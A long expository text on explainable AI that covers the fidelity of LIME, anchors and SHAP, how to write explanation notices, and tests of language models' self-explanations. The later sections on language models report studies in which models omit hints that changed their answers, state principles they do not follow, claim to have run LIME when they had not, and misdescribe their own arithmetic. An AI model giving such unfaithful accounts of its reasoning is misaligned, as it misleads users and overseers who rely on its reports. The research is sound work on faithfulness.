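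Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) point out in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* that practice may have inflated the benefit of explanations in this experiment, because the same students made predictions before and after seeing the explanations. Practice is less likely to explain the gap between anchors and LIME, since students who used one method on the first dataset used the other on the second.

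Ribeiro and colleagues also simulated users who applied LIME's formula to every new case, however distant. These users were right between 65.7% and 81.0% of the time. To match the precision of anchors, they had to ignore any prediction whose probability under the formula fell below a cutoff, which ranged from 67% to 91% depending on the model and dataset. The researchers could find this cutoff only by looking at the test answers, which a real user can't do, so the provider has to supply the limit.

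A rule is less useful if it omits one of its conditions. Liu and Zhang (2022) note in *ReX* that an anchor for text strictly covers only sentences of the same length as the original, although the rule does not include that limit. In their example, a model rated "He never fails in any exam" positive and "He never attends any lecture, so he fails in any exam" negative, but both sentences got the same anchor, "never" and "fails". ReX adds conditions on position, so the first rule requires "fails" to come immediately after "never" and the second requires it to come later.

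Liu and Zhang gave 19 computer science undergraduates explanations of five sentences and asked them to predict the model's rating of ten variants of each. With ordinary anchors, the students attempted 43.9% of the cases and got 48.3% of those right. With the position conditions, they attempted 68.8% and got 87.3% right. In 24.8% of all answers, students applied an ordinary anchor to a sentence of the wrong length when they should have answered "I don't know".

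The comparison favours ReX because the variants differed in length and word order, which ReX was built to handle and ordinary anchors were not. The results also depended heavily on the sentence, and precision with ordinary anchors ranged from 18.1% to 70.6% across the five sentences. But the experiment still shows that people overlook limits they haven't been told about.

Other studies found less benefit from anchors. In *MaNtLE* (2023), which introduces a method for explaining models in ordinary sentences, anchors improved users' predictions of a model in 19% of cases and worsened them in 31%. The figures were 15% and 38% for LIME, and 46% and 19% for MaNtLE's sentences. Participants found the anchors informative but liked them less because they covered so few cases. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) collected 39 user tests of several methods, including anchors, and found that only explanations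 using similar examples definitely helped users predict the effect of changed inputs.

Anchors are least helpful near a decision boundary. One model gave a man a 57% chance of earning over $50,000. The anchor for that prediction had nine conditions, including his age band, race, occupation and country, so it applied to hardly anyone else. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a LIME explanation may give more insight in such cases, though users may still apply it to cases it doesn't cover. A notice can add that the model was close to the opposite decision, which a reader would struggle to infer from either explanation.

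### Ranges, error bars and fidelity scores

A linear explanation doesn't include the conditions under which it holds, so the provider has to add them. The simplest way is to give a range for each feature, such as debts between $15,000 and $25,000. Readers can then check their own records one feature at a time, without calculating a distance. But with 23 features the list is long, and shortening it is risky because the explanation may fail when an unlisted feature leaves its range.

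Telling people about unusual values may not change how much they rely on a model. In a study reported in *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022), explanations that traced large forecasting errors to unusual feature values helped users understand the errors but had no effect on their trust in the model, their support for deploying it or their view of its performance. The work suggests that the model could instead decline to make a prediction when a value is unusual enough.

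Error bars show how precisely an analyst has estimated each attribution. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) introduced BayesLIME, which treats the model's output for each altered copy of the case as a linear formula plus an error. It estimates the size of the error and, separately, a range for each attribution, such as one with a 95% chance of containing it. For one defendant in the COMPAS data, the ranges overlapped after 100 copies, so it was unclear which feature mattered most. After 2,000 copies, the defendant's being female clearly ranked first. An analyst can choose the width of the range in advance, and BayesLIME estimates how many more copies it needs to reach that width.

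Slack and colleagues prove that the uncertainty about the attributions shrinks to zero as the number of copies grows. The linear formula's error remains, so a narrow range is easy to mistake for high fidelity. Suppose LIME explains the product score at (2, 1) by switching features off at random and weights all copies equally. The best linear formula then gives each feature an attribution of 1 and misses the model's output by 0.5 on every copy. With 100 copies, the 95% range for each attribution is about 1 ± 0.2. With 10,000 copies, it is about 1 ± 0.02, but the formula still misses by 0.5.

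A provider that shows the range should therefore show the formula's error next to it. In a study with 31 people, Slack and colleagues hid parts of images to test whether BayesLIME had found the important ones, so the study does not show whether readers would understand either number.

When people are not shown a fidelity score, their trust does not reliably follow how faithful an explanation is. Papenmeier and colleagues recruited 327 people, of whom 286 gave valid responses, to identify offensive tweets with the help of a classifier. Some saw four highlighted words that almost always sufficed to reproduce the classifier's decision, some saw four random words highlighted, and some saw no highlights. Random highlights reduced trust whether the classifier was 76% or 97% accurate, while faithful highlights reduced it only when the classifier was 97% accurate.

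The same experiment shows why a fidelity score needs a comparison. Four randomly chosen words reproduced the 97% accurate classifier's decision for 74% of the test tweets. A reader might think an explanation with 74% fidelity is fairly good unless the notice adds that random highlighting does equally well.

Some methods let the user set the error limit. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) looks for the smallest part of an image that is enough for the model to give the same prediction, at an error rate the user accepts. This suits an analyst who knows what error rate the task allows, but a layperson may not know what to choose. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) found in participants' open answers that most of those without a background in AI did not know how such systems learn and were uncomfortable with numerical metrics. One suggestion was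 to give experts and lay users different versions.

Replacing numbers with words may not solve the problem. In MaNtLE's pilot study, participants had difficulty interpreting quantifiers, the words in its sentences that express how often a statement holds. A count such as "95 of 100 similar cases" may be clearer than a technical score or "usually", but a provider should test the wording on its intended readers first.

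### Several explanations side by side

A single explanation does not show users the choices behind it. Poyiadzi and colleagues propose an interactive display that shows surrogates for many neighbourhood sizes, with the accuracy of each.

The accuracy figures are essential, because coefficients can stay the same while the error grows. For the product score, the best linear fit on any box centred on (2, 1) is x1 + 2 · x2 − 2, if the inputs are evenly spread. The coefficients are therefore the same for boxes of half-width 0.5 and 1, but the largest error is 0.25 in the first box and 1 in the second.

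Lakkaraju and Bastani tried an interactive approach with six law students who had not taken part in the main bail study. The students could use MUSE to ask for different descriptions of the model, such as how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model, compared with about 16 of the 20 students who had seen a fixed explanation without race or gender. If the two groups were otherwise comparable, chance alone would produce such a low result in about one in a hundred studies. But with only six students, the true rate of trust could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to above 60%.

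The follow-up cannot show that asking questions was what helped. In the main study, only about one in ten students trusted the model after seeing a fixed explanation that included race and gender, so seeing those features may have been enough. The six students also knew what to ask, because they had already taken the survey about which features a model should leave out. For readers who don't know what to ask, a provider could run the obvious comparisons and include them with every explanation.

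### Withholding a poor explanation

If an explanation is too inaccurate, the provider can decline to give it. In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) propose withholding the prediction as well, so that a person decides the case. They train a second model to score the quality of each explanation, and the system withholds both if the score is below a threshold. A higher threshold lets through fewer poor explanations but sends more cases to staff. They suggest setting the threshold according to how many cases the staff can handle, or so that the share of cases sent to staff equals the share of poor explanations in the training data.

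The second model worked well on some datasets with simulated quality ratings, but less well with human ratings. Stradiotti and colleagues collected ratings of 1,050 explanations for predictions of whether a football shot would score, with five people rating each explanation. The second model gave a good explanation a higher score than a poor one 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The prediction model's confidence was no better than guessing for this, so a provider can't assume that people will be satisfied with an explanation whenever the model is confident. The study did not test whether withholding explanations led people to make better decisions.

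In the simulated ratings, an explanation could count as poor because it gave high importance to a feature that the researchers had marked as irrelevant. On three datasets, they chose those features for fairness reasons or because the features might be spurious. The system could therefore withhold an explanation that correctly showed the model's reliance on such a feature. Sending the case to a person may protect that applicant, but an auditor still needs to see the explanation. A notice about fidelity should use a threshold based only on measured fidelity.

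A provider may also withhold the explanation but let the decision stand. This would be the honest course in the case of the HELOC applicant whose LIME explanation had no trust region, but it would leave her with nothing to check or contest, and a law that requires reasons may not allow it. The lender could instead try another explanation method, or query the model about the specific changes she is considering. A provider that uses a fixed threshold will also withhold more explanations from groups for whom fidelity is lower, so it should count refusals by group.

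### A worked notice

Suppose a lender uses the product score as a risk score, where x1 is an applicant's debt in units of $10,000 and x2 is how many months late her payments are. The lender flags any score of 1 or more. One applicant owes $20,000 and is one month late, so her score is 2. The explanation of her score is the linear formula x1 + 2 · x2 − 2, with an error limit of 0.25 and a trust region of half-width 0.5.

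The version for an analyst could be a table.

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Question answered | How the model's score changes when x1 and x2 move away from (2, 1) |
| Inputs covered | x1 from 1.5 to 2.5 and x2 from 0.5 to 1.5, in any combination |
| Fidelity | Largest error 0.25, at the corners; mean absolute error 0.06 if inputs are evenly spread; both calculated from the model's formula |
| Known failures | Too low if both inputs rise or both fall, too high if they move in opposite directions; at (4, 3) it gives 8 and the model gives 12 |
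| Do not infer | That the model adds its inputs, that x2 has the larger effect for every applicant, or that either input causes default |

The version for the applicant has to be shorter and use her own figures:

> Your risk score is 2, based on the $20,000 you owe and your payments being one month late. We flag scores of 1 or more. If you owed $5,000 less, your score would fall by 0.5. If your payments were half a month less late, it would fall by 1. Smaller changes have proportionally smaller effects. You can add the effects to estimate your score after both changes, but the result could be wrong by up to 0.25. If your estimate is between 0.75 and 1.25, we might or might not flag your score, so you can ask us for the exact one. These figures apply only if you owe between $15,000 and $25,000 and your payments are between half a month and one and a half months late. Outside those limits,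 you can ask us to calculate a new score. The figures describe how we calculate your score. They don't measure how likely you are to repay a loan, and they may not apply to other people.

Users need to be told to ask for an exact score because an accurate explanation can still give the wrong decision. If the applicant reduces her debt to $17,000 and her lateness to 0.6 months, she is well inside the region where the explanation holds. The explanation gives a score of 1.7 + 1.2 − 2 = 0.9, so she would expect to avoid a flag, but the model gives 1.7 × 0.6 = 1.02 and flags her.

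The applicant's version omits the formula, the direction of the errors and the fact that the model multiplies its inputs. The analyst's version omits the flagging threshold and how many real applicants fall inside the region. If the model's formula were unknown, the analyst's version would also need to include the number of test queries, how the analyst chose them and the version of the model. Neither version covers how well the score predicts default.

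Both versions are also stricter than necessary. If the applicant stays one month late, the explanation is exact however much debt she repays, but a box cannot express this. If she plans only to repay debt, the lender could replace most of the notice with one sentence: "While your payments are one month late, every $10,000 you repay lowers your score by 1."

### The costs of a notice

Longer notices take more effort to read. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a study of 100 people in which longer explanations, repeated variables and more separate ideas slowed participants down and made them less satisfied. In another study it reviews, people did no better at their task when given more information. Neither study shows how many people would skip a notice altogether, and an applicant at home can stop reading more easily than a participant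 in an experiment. The notice should therefore put the limits an applicant is most likely to cross early, and the technical details can go in a separate document.

A stated region can also create false confidence. Readers may take its precise limits to mean that the lender has checked the decision itself, when the lender has checked only how well the explanation matches the model. *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024) reports a related effect among 1,200 people who identified biological species with the help of a model. Compared with people who saw only the model's predictions, those who also saw explanations copied the predictions more often, including wrong ones, and were not significantly more accurate. The study did not use regions, so it is indirect evidence.

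Some regions are meaningless to a layperson because they are defined by features she cannot interpret. An applicant can check whether she owes less than $25,000, but not whether the third coordinate of a compressed representation is between 0.2 and 0.4. The provider could translate such limits into examples of changes that stay within the region, or offer a calculator that runs the model on a proposed change. A calculator would suit the non-experts in a study cited by *A Comprehensive Perspective*, who disliked static explanations and preferred to ask questions in conversation. It would also show users the model's actual score, so they would not need to know where the explanation holds.

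No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether people limit their use of an explanation to the region where they are told it holds. The anchors study comes closest, but there the limits were part of the rule, and in Liu and Zhang's study nobody told the students about the length limit. A direct test would give all participants the same linear explanation but tell only half of them where it holds. It would then ask everyone to predict the model's output for cases inside and outside that region, with "I don't know" as an option. If the notice works, the group that received it should choose "I don't know" more often than the other group outside the region, but not inside it.

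## Checking explanations of language models

Analysts can also test an explanation that contains no formula by asking readers to use it to predict the model's outputs. A language model can write its own account of why it gave an answer. Such a self-explanation takes little effort to produce and anyone can read it, but it isn't guaranteed to match how the model reached the answer. An analyst can't run it on new inputs, as she could with a linear surrogate, so someone has to read it and predict what the model will do.

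### Predicting a model from its own account

Suppose a language model reads a description of a patient, answers that he probably has heart disease and gives his age as the main reason. If age did matter, a reader of this explanation should be better at guessing the model's answer for a similar but younger patient. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn this idea into a measurement. A second model, the predictor, sees the original question, the first model's answer and a changed version of the question. It predicts the first model's answer to the changed question twice, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

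gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. A gain of zero means the explanation didn't help, and a negative gain means it made the predictions worse.

The score depends on how the analyst changes the questions, just as fidelity depends on the neighbourhood. Earlier studies often altered one thing at a time or inserted random words, which can produce questions that nobody would ask. If the change is too large, the predictor needs information about how the model handles the new facts, which the explanation may not cover. Mayne and colleagues used pairs of real records that differed in at most two features. They took 1,000 pairs from each of seven datasets, on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, employee turnover, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Every question had two possible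 answers.

They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families and averaged the results over five predictors. Every model's explanations raised accuracy, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, and the gains ranged from 11% to 36.5%. The average gain by dataset was lowest for the moral dilemmas, at 6%, and highest for diabetes, at 42.8%. Larger models had higher gains within the Qwen 3 family, but the commercial models showed no clear trend.

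No explanation could achieve a gain of 100%, because the models sometimes give different answers when asked the same question again. For one Qwen model, a predictor that always gave the model's most likely answer would have had a gain of 77.8%, while the explanations achieved 35.6%. Randomness therefore accounts for only about a third of the gap between 35.6% and 100%.

A more serious doubt is whether the explanations describe the model at all. A sensible medical explanation might help a predictor just by stating how age usually relates to heart disease. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer.

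| Model family | Gain with own explanation | Gain with an outsider's explanation | Outsider's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

The models' own explanations did better in all five model families, and chance is unlikely to explain the differences. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some access to their own decision-making. But the advantage is small, and explanations from another model, which had no such access, produced about nine tenths of the gain. The other model's explanations aren't evidence that a model can report on itself, though they may still have been true, since models trained on similar text probably weigh a patient's features in similar ways.

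The averages also include explanations that misled the predictors. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. Across the ten models for which they list rates, the share of such cases ranged from 5.8% (Gemini 3 Flash) to 15.1% (the smallest Qwen 3 model). In one moral dilemma, continuing straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men, whereas a reader who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue straight.

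In the income dataset, changes in education and occupation raised the rate of highly misleading explanations, but changes in race, sex or age did not. The misleading explanations therefore seem to reflect the models' trouble describing how they used relevant features more than an attempt to conceal their use of sensitive ones. The models had no obvious incentive to mislead in this setting, and Mayne and colleagues leave open whether the results carry over to settings where models do have one.

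### Influences that a model leaves out

Other studies have looked for influences that a model fails to mention. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that an expert favoured one option. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%.

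These results are compatible with the positive ones because the two tests change different things. Suppose a model applies a simple rule to patients' records unless the question contains a hint, which it follows instead. Its explanations describe the rule accurately but never mention hints. On 1,000 changed records without hints, a reader of the explanations predicts every answer correctly. If an analyst adds 50 questions whose hints contradict the rule, the reader gets all 50 wrong, but her overall accuracy is still 95%. A study of hints examines only cases like those 50, in which the explanation never mentions the hint that determined the answer.

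The gain and the omission rate measure different things, so neither can replace the other. The gain measures how much an explanation helps on average when ordinary features change. The omission rate covers only cases where one particular influence has changed the answer, and it doesn't measure how often that influence occurs in practice. A hospital worried that its model defers to the referring doctor's opinion should add and remove that opinion and check both the answer and the explanation, because a good average gain on patients' records would not rule out the problem.

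Mayne and colleagues argue that hint tests become less useful as models improve, because an explanation doesn't need to mention a hint that the model ignored. This is a fair objection to using only hint tests. But a model that no longer follows planted hints may still leave other influences out of its explanations, and a test built from existing records will miss any influence those records don't contain.

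### Self-explanations compared with attributions

A self-explanation can also be a feature attribution, if the user asks the model to score each part of the input. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, compared such scores with those of post hoc methods. The task was to decide whether two records describe the same thing, for example whether "Nikon D850" and "Nikon D750" are the same camera. They used Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B on ten datasets, with three styles of prompt. The models scored either whole fields, such as the price, or single words, and also proposed counterfactuals.

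Teofili and colleagues ran a deletion test on the scores. They removed the highest-scoring parts of each record, from the top 10% up to the top 90%, and measured how well the model still performed. They plotted performance against the share removed and took the area under the curve, which is small if performance falls quickly. The post hoc figures in the table include a hybrid method described below.

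| Test | Self-explanations | Post hoc and hybrid methods |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve, whole fields (lower is better) | 0.15 to 0.32 | Below 0.1 |
| Area under the curve, single words (lower is better) | 0.13 to 0.31 | Below 0.1 |
| Counterfactuals that reversed the answer, whole fields | 63% to 81% | 82% to 100% |

The comparison favours the post hoc methods because they make the same kinds of change as the tests. LEMON, a relative of LIME, masks or replaces parts of the records. CERTA copies values from other records until the answer flips, so all its counterfactuals worked, as expected. Han and colleagues had found the same advantage in tests of numerical models. Even so, between about a fifth and more than a third of the models' own field-level counterfactuals failed to reverse the answer, which is a defect regardless of how well the post hoc methods did.

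The self-explanations were also unstable. For the same prediction by Claude or Llama, two different prompts often produced rankings of fields with a correlation between 0 and 0.5, where 1 means complete agreement. Fields that scored highly as a whole often did not contain the highest-scoring words.

Teofili and colleagues then asked the models how they had calculated the scores, and collected 20 replies from each. ChatGPT-5 usually wrote that it had run LIME, and quoted LIME's formulas, but several of its replies called the numbers "illustrative placeholders". Claude described a rule of thumb and wrote that it had not run the full algorithm. Llama's account changed from one record to the next. None of the three had used a formal attribution method, so a provider should not present such scores to users as measurements.

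For Claude, explanations also scored much worse on the test when the prediction was wrong, under two of the three prompts. Teofili and colleagues suggest that models may rationalise their mistakes, but the worse scores could also come from the test itself. If performance means agreement with the correct answers, removing the words that caused a mistake can improve performance, so an explanation that correctly identifies those words gets a worse score.

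Post hoc methods need many queries for each explanation, which is expensive with a large language model. The hybrid method, ELLMER, collects the parts of the records that the model ranks highest under several prompts and uses a post hoc method to test only those. ELLMER's results were close to those of the full methods. The paper reports a saving of up to tenfold in one place and ten- to a hundredfold in another. The method could miss an influence that the model never mentions. It widens its search when the selected parts have low total scores, but those scores also come from the model.

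The poor results for scores are compatible with the positive case for prose explanations. Mayne and colleagues compare an explanation with no explanation, whereas Teofili and colleagues compare it with a method that queries the model repeatedly, so an explanation could be better than none but worse than repeated queries. A model may also be able to write that the product number mattered most but unable to give every word a meaningful score. Testing both kinds of explanation on the same changed inputs would show how much the choice of comparison and the form of the explanation each matter.

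### Replacement models and their error terms

Researchers with access to a model's internal calculations can build a simplified copy of them instead of relying on what the model writes. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) describes one way to do this. A language model processes text in layers. In each layer, attention moves information between words, and a block of artificial neurons transforms the information held at each word. Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic's researchers trained a second network, called a transcoder, to reproduce the blocks' outputs using a much larger set of components, only a few of which are active at once. People can often label these components, called features, by looking at the texts that activate them.

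A replacement model uses the transcoder in place of the original blocks. In an 18-layer research model, the best replacement predicted the same next word as the original for only about half of the test prompts.

To study one prompt, the researchers subtracted the transcoder's output from the original block's output at each word and layer. They added these errors back and fixed the attention patterns at their original values. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the original model's output for that prompt. This match is guaranteed by construction, like the match between SHAP's attributions and the model's output for the case being explained, so it is not evidence that the features are right.

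Suppose, for simplicity, that a block's output is a single number. On one prompt, the original block gives 5 and the active features add up to 4.2, so an error term of 0.8 is added to restore the 5. On a second prompt, the original block gives 7 and the features add up to 4.5. Reusing the stored error gives 5.3, which is 1.7 too low. The researchers would have to calculate a new error of 2.5, and they still would not know what produced it. If the errors contribute heavily to an answer, the labelled features explain only part of how the model produced it.

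The researchers therefore tested their explanations by altering features inside the original model and seeing whether its output changed as expected. In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), they applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A later paper, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), extended the method to attention, which the original method had taken as given.

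Analyzing a model's internal computation can expose a false explanation that would pass a prediction test. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described the school method of carrying the one. The internal analysis instead found two parallel routes, one estimating the size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. A reader who believed the model's account would still predict its answers to other sums correctly, because carrying the one gives the same results.

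### How simplified models fail on new data

A replacement model may also agree with the original only on text like that used to build and test it. For example, part of a network might calculate a + 5b from two internal signals. On familiar text, a varies between −10 and 10, while b stays within 0.01 of zero. A researcher who keeps only the signal that varies most will drop b, which changes the result by at most 0.05 on that text. If b reaches 1 on new text, the simplified version will be off by 5.

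*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) reports this kind of failure in small language models trained on sequences of brackets. The sequences used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The models had to predict which type would close next, which required finding the most recent bracket still open. Bracket sequences are artificial, but they let the researchers control exactly what was new in each test.

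The trained models had two layers. Friedman and colleagues simplified the signals that determine where the second layer's attention goes, either by keeping only a few directions of variation or by sorting the signals into clusters. They based both simplifications on 1,000 training sequences. They then tested the simplified and original models on familiar arrangements of opening and closing brackets with different bracket types, on new arrangements, and on deeper nesting than in training.

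On familiar arrangements, the simplified model needed only four directions to make nearly the same predictions as the original model. On new arrangements, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Someone who had studied only the simplified model would have underestimated what the original had learned.

A third simplification, which used no training data, directed all of the second layer's attention to the single highest-scoring position. This version followed the original closely on new arrangements but not on deeper nesting, where the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified version did slightly better. A simplified model can therefore make a network look more capable than it is, as well as less.

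Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models that they trained on Java code and tested on deeper nesting and other programming languages. The gaps were wider for predictions that require one exact piece of information, such as which bracket to close, than for predictions with several clues nearby. This is a reason to be especially cautious when a simplified model appears to reveal a precise procedure.

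Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a related problem in 2025, when it used sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' messages. Like transcoders, sparse autoencoders break a network's internal signals into many features. Detectors that used a few of these features could fit familiar kinds of message well, but they did worse on new kinds than a simple detector that used the raw signals. The experiment tested detectors rather than full replacement models, so it supports Friedman and colleagues only indirectly. Together, the results make it unsafe to assume that a match measured on ordinary text, such as the one for Anthropic's replacement models, will hold for unusual requests. An analyst who wants to predict how a model will behave on such requests should measure the agreement and the error terms on examples of them.

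### Language models built to be interpretable

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) argues that these difficulties have a common cause. Standard training rewards a language model for predicting text, but does not require its internal signals to divide into meaningful parts or its written reasons to match its calculation. Post hoc methods look for structure that training did not create. For example, a classifier may detect information about grammar in a network's signals even if the network never uses that information. The paper also cites work in which sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points found different features.

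The argument shows that nothing guarantees a faithful explanation, and its proponents accept that post hoc methods can succeed in principle. Some of their wording goes further, such as the claim that models' verbal explanations "have no reason to match" their internal computations. Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage for models' own explanations, which suggests that some connection can arise without anyone training for it.

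Madsen and colleagues propose building the connection in from the start, by training a model to meet five conditions:

- the parts named in an explanation belong to the calculation that produces the output;
- the explanation predicts what happens when someone changes those parts;
- the changes are of a kind that the model met in training;
- the human-readable labels describe what the parts contain;
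- the named parts account for a stated share of the output, and the explanation reports the remainder.

The paper's example is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs. The model was trained to fill in masked words, so masking a word to see whether it mattered avoids the odd inputs that deletion tests can create. The paper's word scores, however, come from integrated gradients with the mask as the baseline. This method runs the model on blends of the mask and the word, which were absent from training, so masking the word outright is the safer test.

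To explain the output in terms of ideas, Guide Labs added a concept module just before the final step. An automated system had labelled the training text with more than 33,000 concepts, such as a topic or a tone of voice. The module splits the network's last internal signal into labelled concepts, unlabelled concepts that the model develops for itself, and a residual that neither captures. Because the final step is linear, the score of each candidate word is exactly

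labelled concepts + unlabelled concepts + residual.

The residual has the same role here as the error terms in a replacement model, but the split is built into the model and holds for every input. After the second stage of training, labelled and unlabelled concepts together accounted for 87.6% of the output on average. If labelled concepts contribute 3 to a word's score, unlabelled ones 4 and the residual 1, the concepts' share is 7/8, or 87.5%, but the labelled share is only 3/8. The labelled share measures how much of an answer a user can read in plain language.

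The split also begins only at the end of the network, so it can show that the concept of gardening raised the score of the word "soil", but not why the earlier layers activated that concept. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim to make the whole model understandable.

The labels seem reasonably good. In a small study, people rated how well a label fitted a concept's characteristic words on a scale from 1 to 5. The system's labels averaged 3.98, labels written by people averaged 3.50, and deliberately wrong but similar labels averaged 2.72. The study did not test whether the trained model used each concept as its label suggests. A language model judged this separately by comparing each label with the words that the concept made more likely, and its ratings averaged 3.77 out of 5.

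Labelled and unlabelled concepts can also overlap, which makes it less clear how much each contributes. By one measure, this overlap rose from 1.55 to 2.86 when Guide Labs trained the model to follow instructions. Madsen and colleagues suggest that concepts may be expressed differently in conversations, but they have not established the cause.

Strengthening a concept and observing how the text changes is a more direct test. The researchers scored the results from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for the quality of the writing. In the first version of the model, strengthening a concept produced a presence score of 1.07, compared with 0.91 when they asked for it in the prompt. But the quality score was 0.97, compared with 1.59 for prompting, and about a third of the concepts never became active. The model's training had not included such changes, so the test violated the paper's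 third condition. After training that included them, the scores rose to 1.25 for presence and 1.06 for quality.

An interpretable model of this kind also has drawbacks. Guide Labs had to label about 11 billion passages before training. The concept module adds only about 4% to the number of parameters at this size. Madsen and colleagues compared smaller models with and without the module and concluded that it imposes a small penalty that doesn't change with scale. They tested each type of model at only four levels of computing power, and some of their estimates are very uncertain. Their fitted curve was fairly accurate for Steerling-8B, though, predicting an error of 2.61 when the actual error was 2.72.

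On seven standard tests, the version of Steerling-8B without instruction training averaged 51.6. Six models of similar size from other developers scored between 48.2 and 67.3, and their average of 57.8 put Steerling-8B about 11% behind. This is a respectable result, because Steerling-8B used between a sixteenth and a half of their computing power. After instruction training, it averaged 33.6 on a different set of six tests, 26% below the 45.4 average of five comparable models. The other models also differ in their training data and methods, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the gap comes from the concept module. A fair test at this size would compare Steerling-8B with an ordinary model that had the same data, computing power and training methods.

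## Deciding whether an approximate explanation is good enough

An institution that uses a black box has to decide whether an approximate explanation will do, or whether to replace the black box with a model that people can read. Measured fidelity can't settle this alone, because the same explanation may be good enough for one purpose and not for another. The decision depends mainly on four questions:

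- What does a wrong explanation cost, and who pays?
- Who supplies the explanation, and would the supplier gain from a misleading one?
- Can the recipient check it against the model?
- Would an interpretable model do the job about as well?

Suppose an explanation correctly describes a loan model for 95% of applicants. In the other 5% of cases, a developer who relies on it may lose an afternoon looking for a fault that doesn't exist, while an applicant may spend a year paying off a debt that had nothing to do with her rejection.

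### Debugging a model and contesting a decision

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish cooperative settings, where everyone wants the same thing, from adversarial ones, where the supplier and recipient of an explanation have opposing interests. They count debugging and scientific research as cooperative, and medical diagnosis as partly so. Their main adversarial example is a bank that refuses a loan to a customer who wants to challenge the refusal.

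A developer who debugs her own model both produces and uses the explanation. She has no reason to pick a flattering one, and she can check it by changing an input and running the model again. An explanation method that is often wrong can still save her time if it sometimes points to a fault she would have missed.

Rudin describes a neural network that picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicated the type of equipment and not the patient's condition. She thinks an interpretable model, or even a black box with explanations, would have exposed the problem. That may be too optimistic about explanations. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues, which found that post hoc explanations may fail to reveal a misleading cue. A developer can investigate a suspicious explanation, but one that looks reasonable is weak evidence that the model is sound.

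The rejected applicant is in a much weaker position. The bank chooses the explanation, knowing that she may use it against the bank. She usually can't run the model, and she can infer little about other inputs from a local explanation unless she knows what kind of model the bank used. Bordt and colleagues add that a one-off exchange removes an ordinary incentive to be honest, because the applicant may never deal with the bank again, whereas a colleague who keeps giving bad reasons loses credibility.

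### When the supplier and the recipient want different things

According to Bordt and colleagues, a complicated model usually has no single true reason for a decision, so the supplier has to choose among many plausible explanations. Even the product score has several correct sets of attributions at (2, 1). An applicant who received one of them would have no grounds for calling it wrong and wouldn't know that the others existed.

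Bordt and colleagues found the same ambiguity in trained models on ordinary datasets. They used four methods to explain an income model's prediction for one person. SHAP attributed much of the prediction to the person's age, while a method based on counterfactuals ranked capital gains highest. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant.

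Explanations also depend on the choice of model. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest made the same prediction for 94% of test cases, but their SHAP explanations could differ even in those cases. When Bordt and colleagues generated counterfactuals for a typical applicant in the German data, fewer than half of those that worked for boosted decision trees also worked for a logistic regression. An applicant might therefore get different advice from two banks whose models both rejected her.

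A bank can act honestly, follow its software's default settings, and still end up with an explanation that suits it. Researchers have also shown that suppliers can deliberately make an explanation look harmless.

The argument is strongest when nobody has specified what question the explanation should answer. A regulator could require every lender to use the same method, baseline and settings, which would remove much of their discretion. Some questions also have one correct answer for a given model, such as whether $5,000 more income would have changed the decision. But lenders would still choose their own models, and a regulator would struggle to show that one accurate model was a less legitimate choice than another.

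Bordt and colleagues then ask whether an outside examiner could solve the problem by checking the explanations. She would need to be able to run the model to find out whether an explanation has anything to do with the decision. But then she could test the model directly, for instance by comparing its decisions for different groups on data she chooses, so they conclude that the supplier's explanations would be useless to her. With access to the source code and training data, she could rule out some kinds of manipulation, but she would still have no correct explanation to compare with the supplier's.

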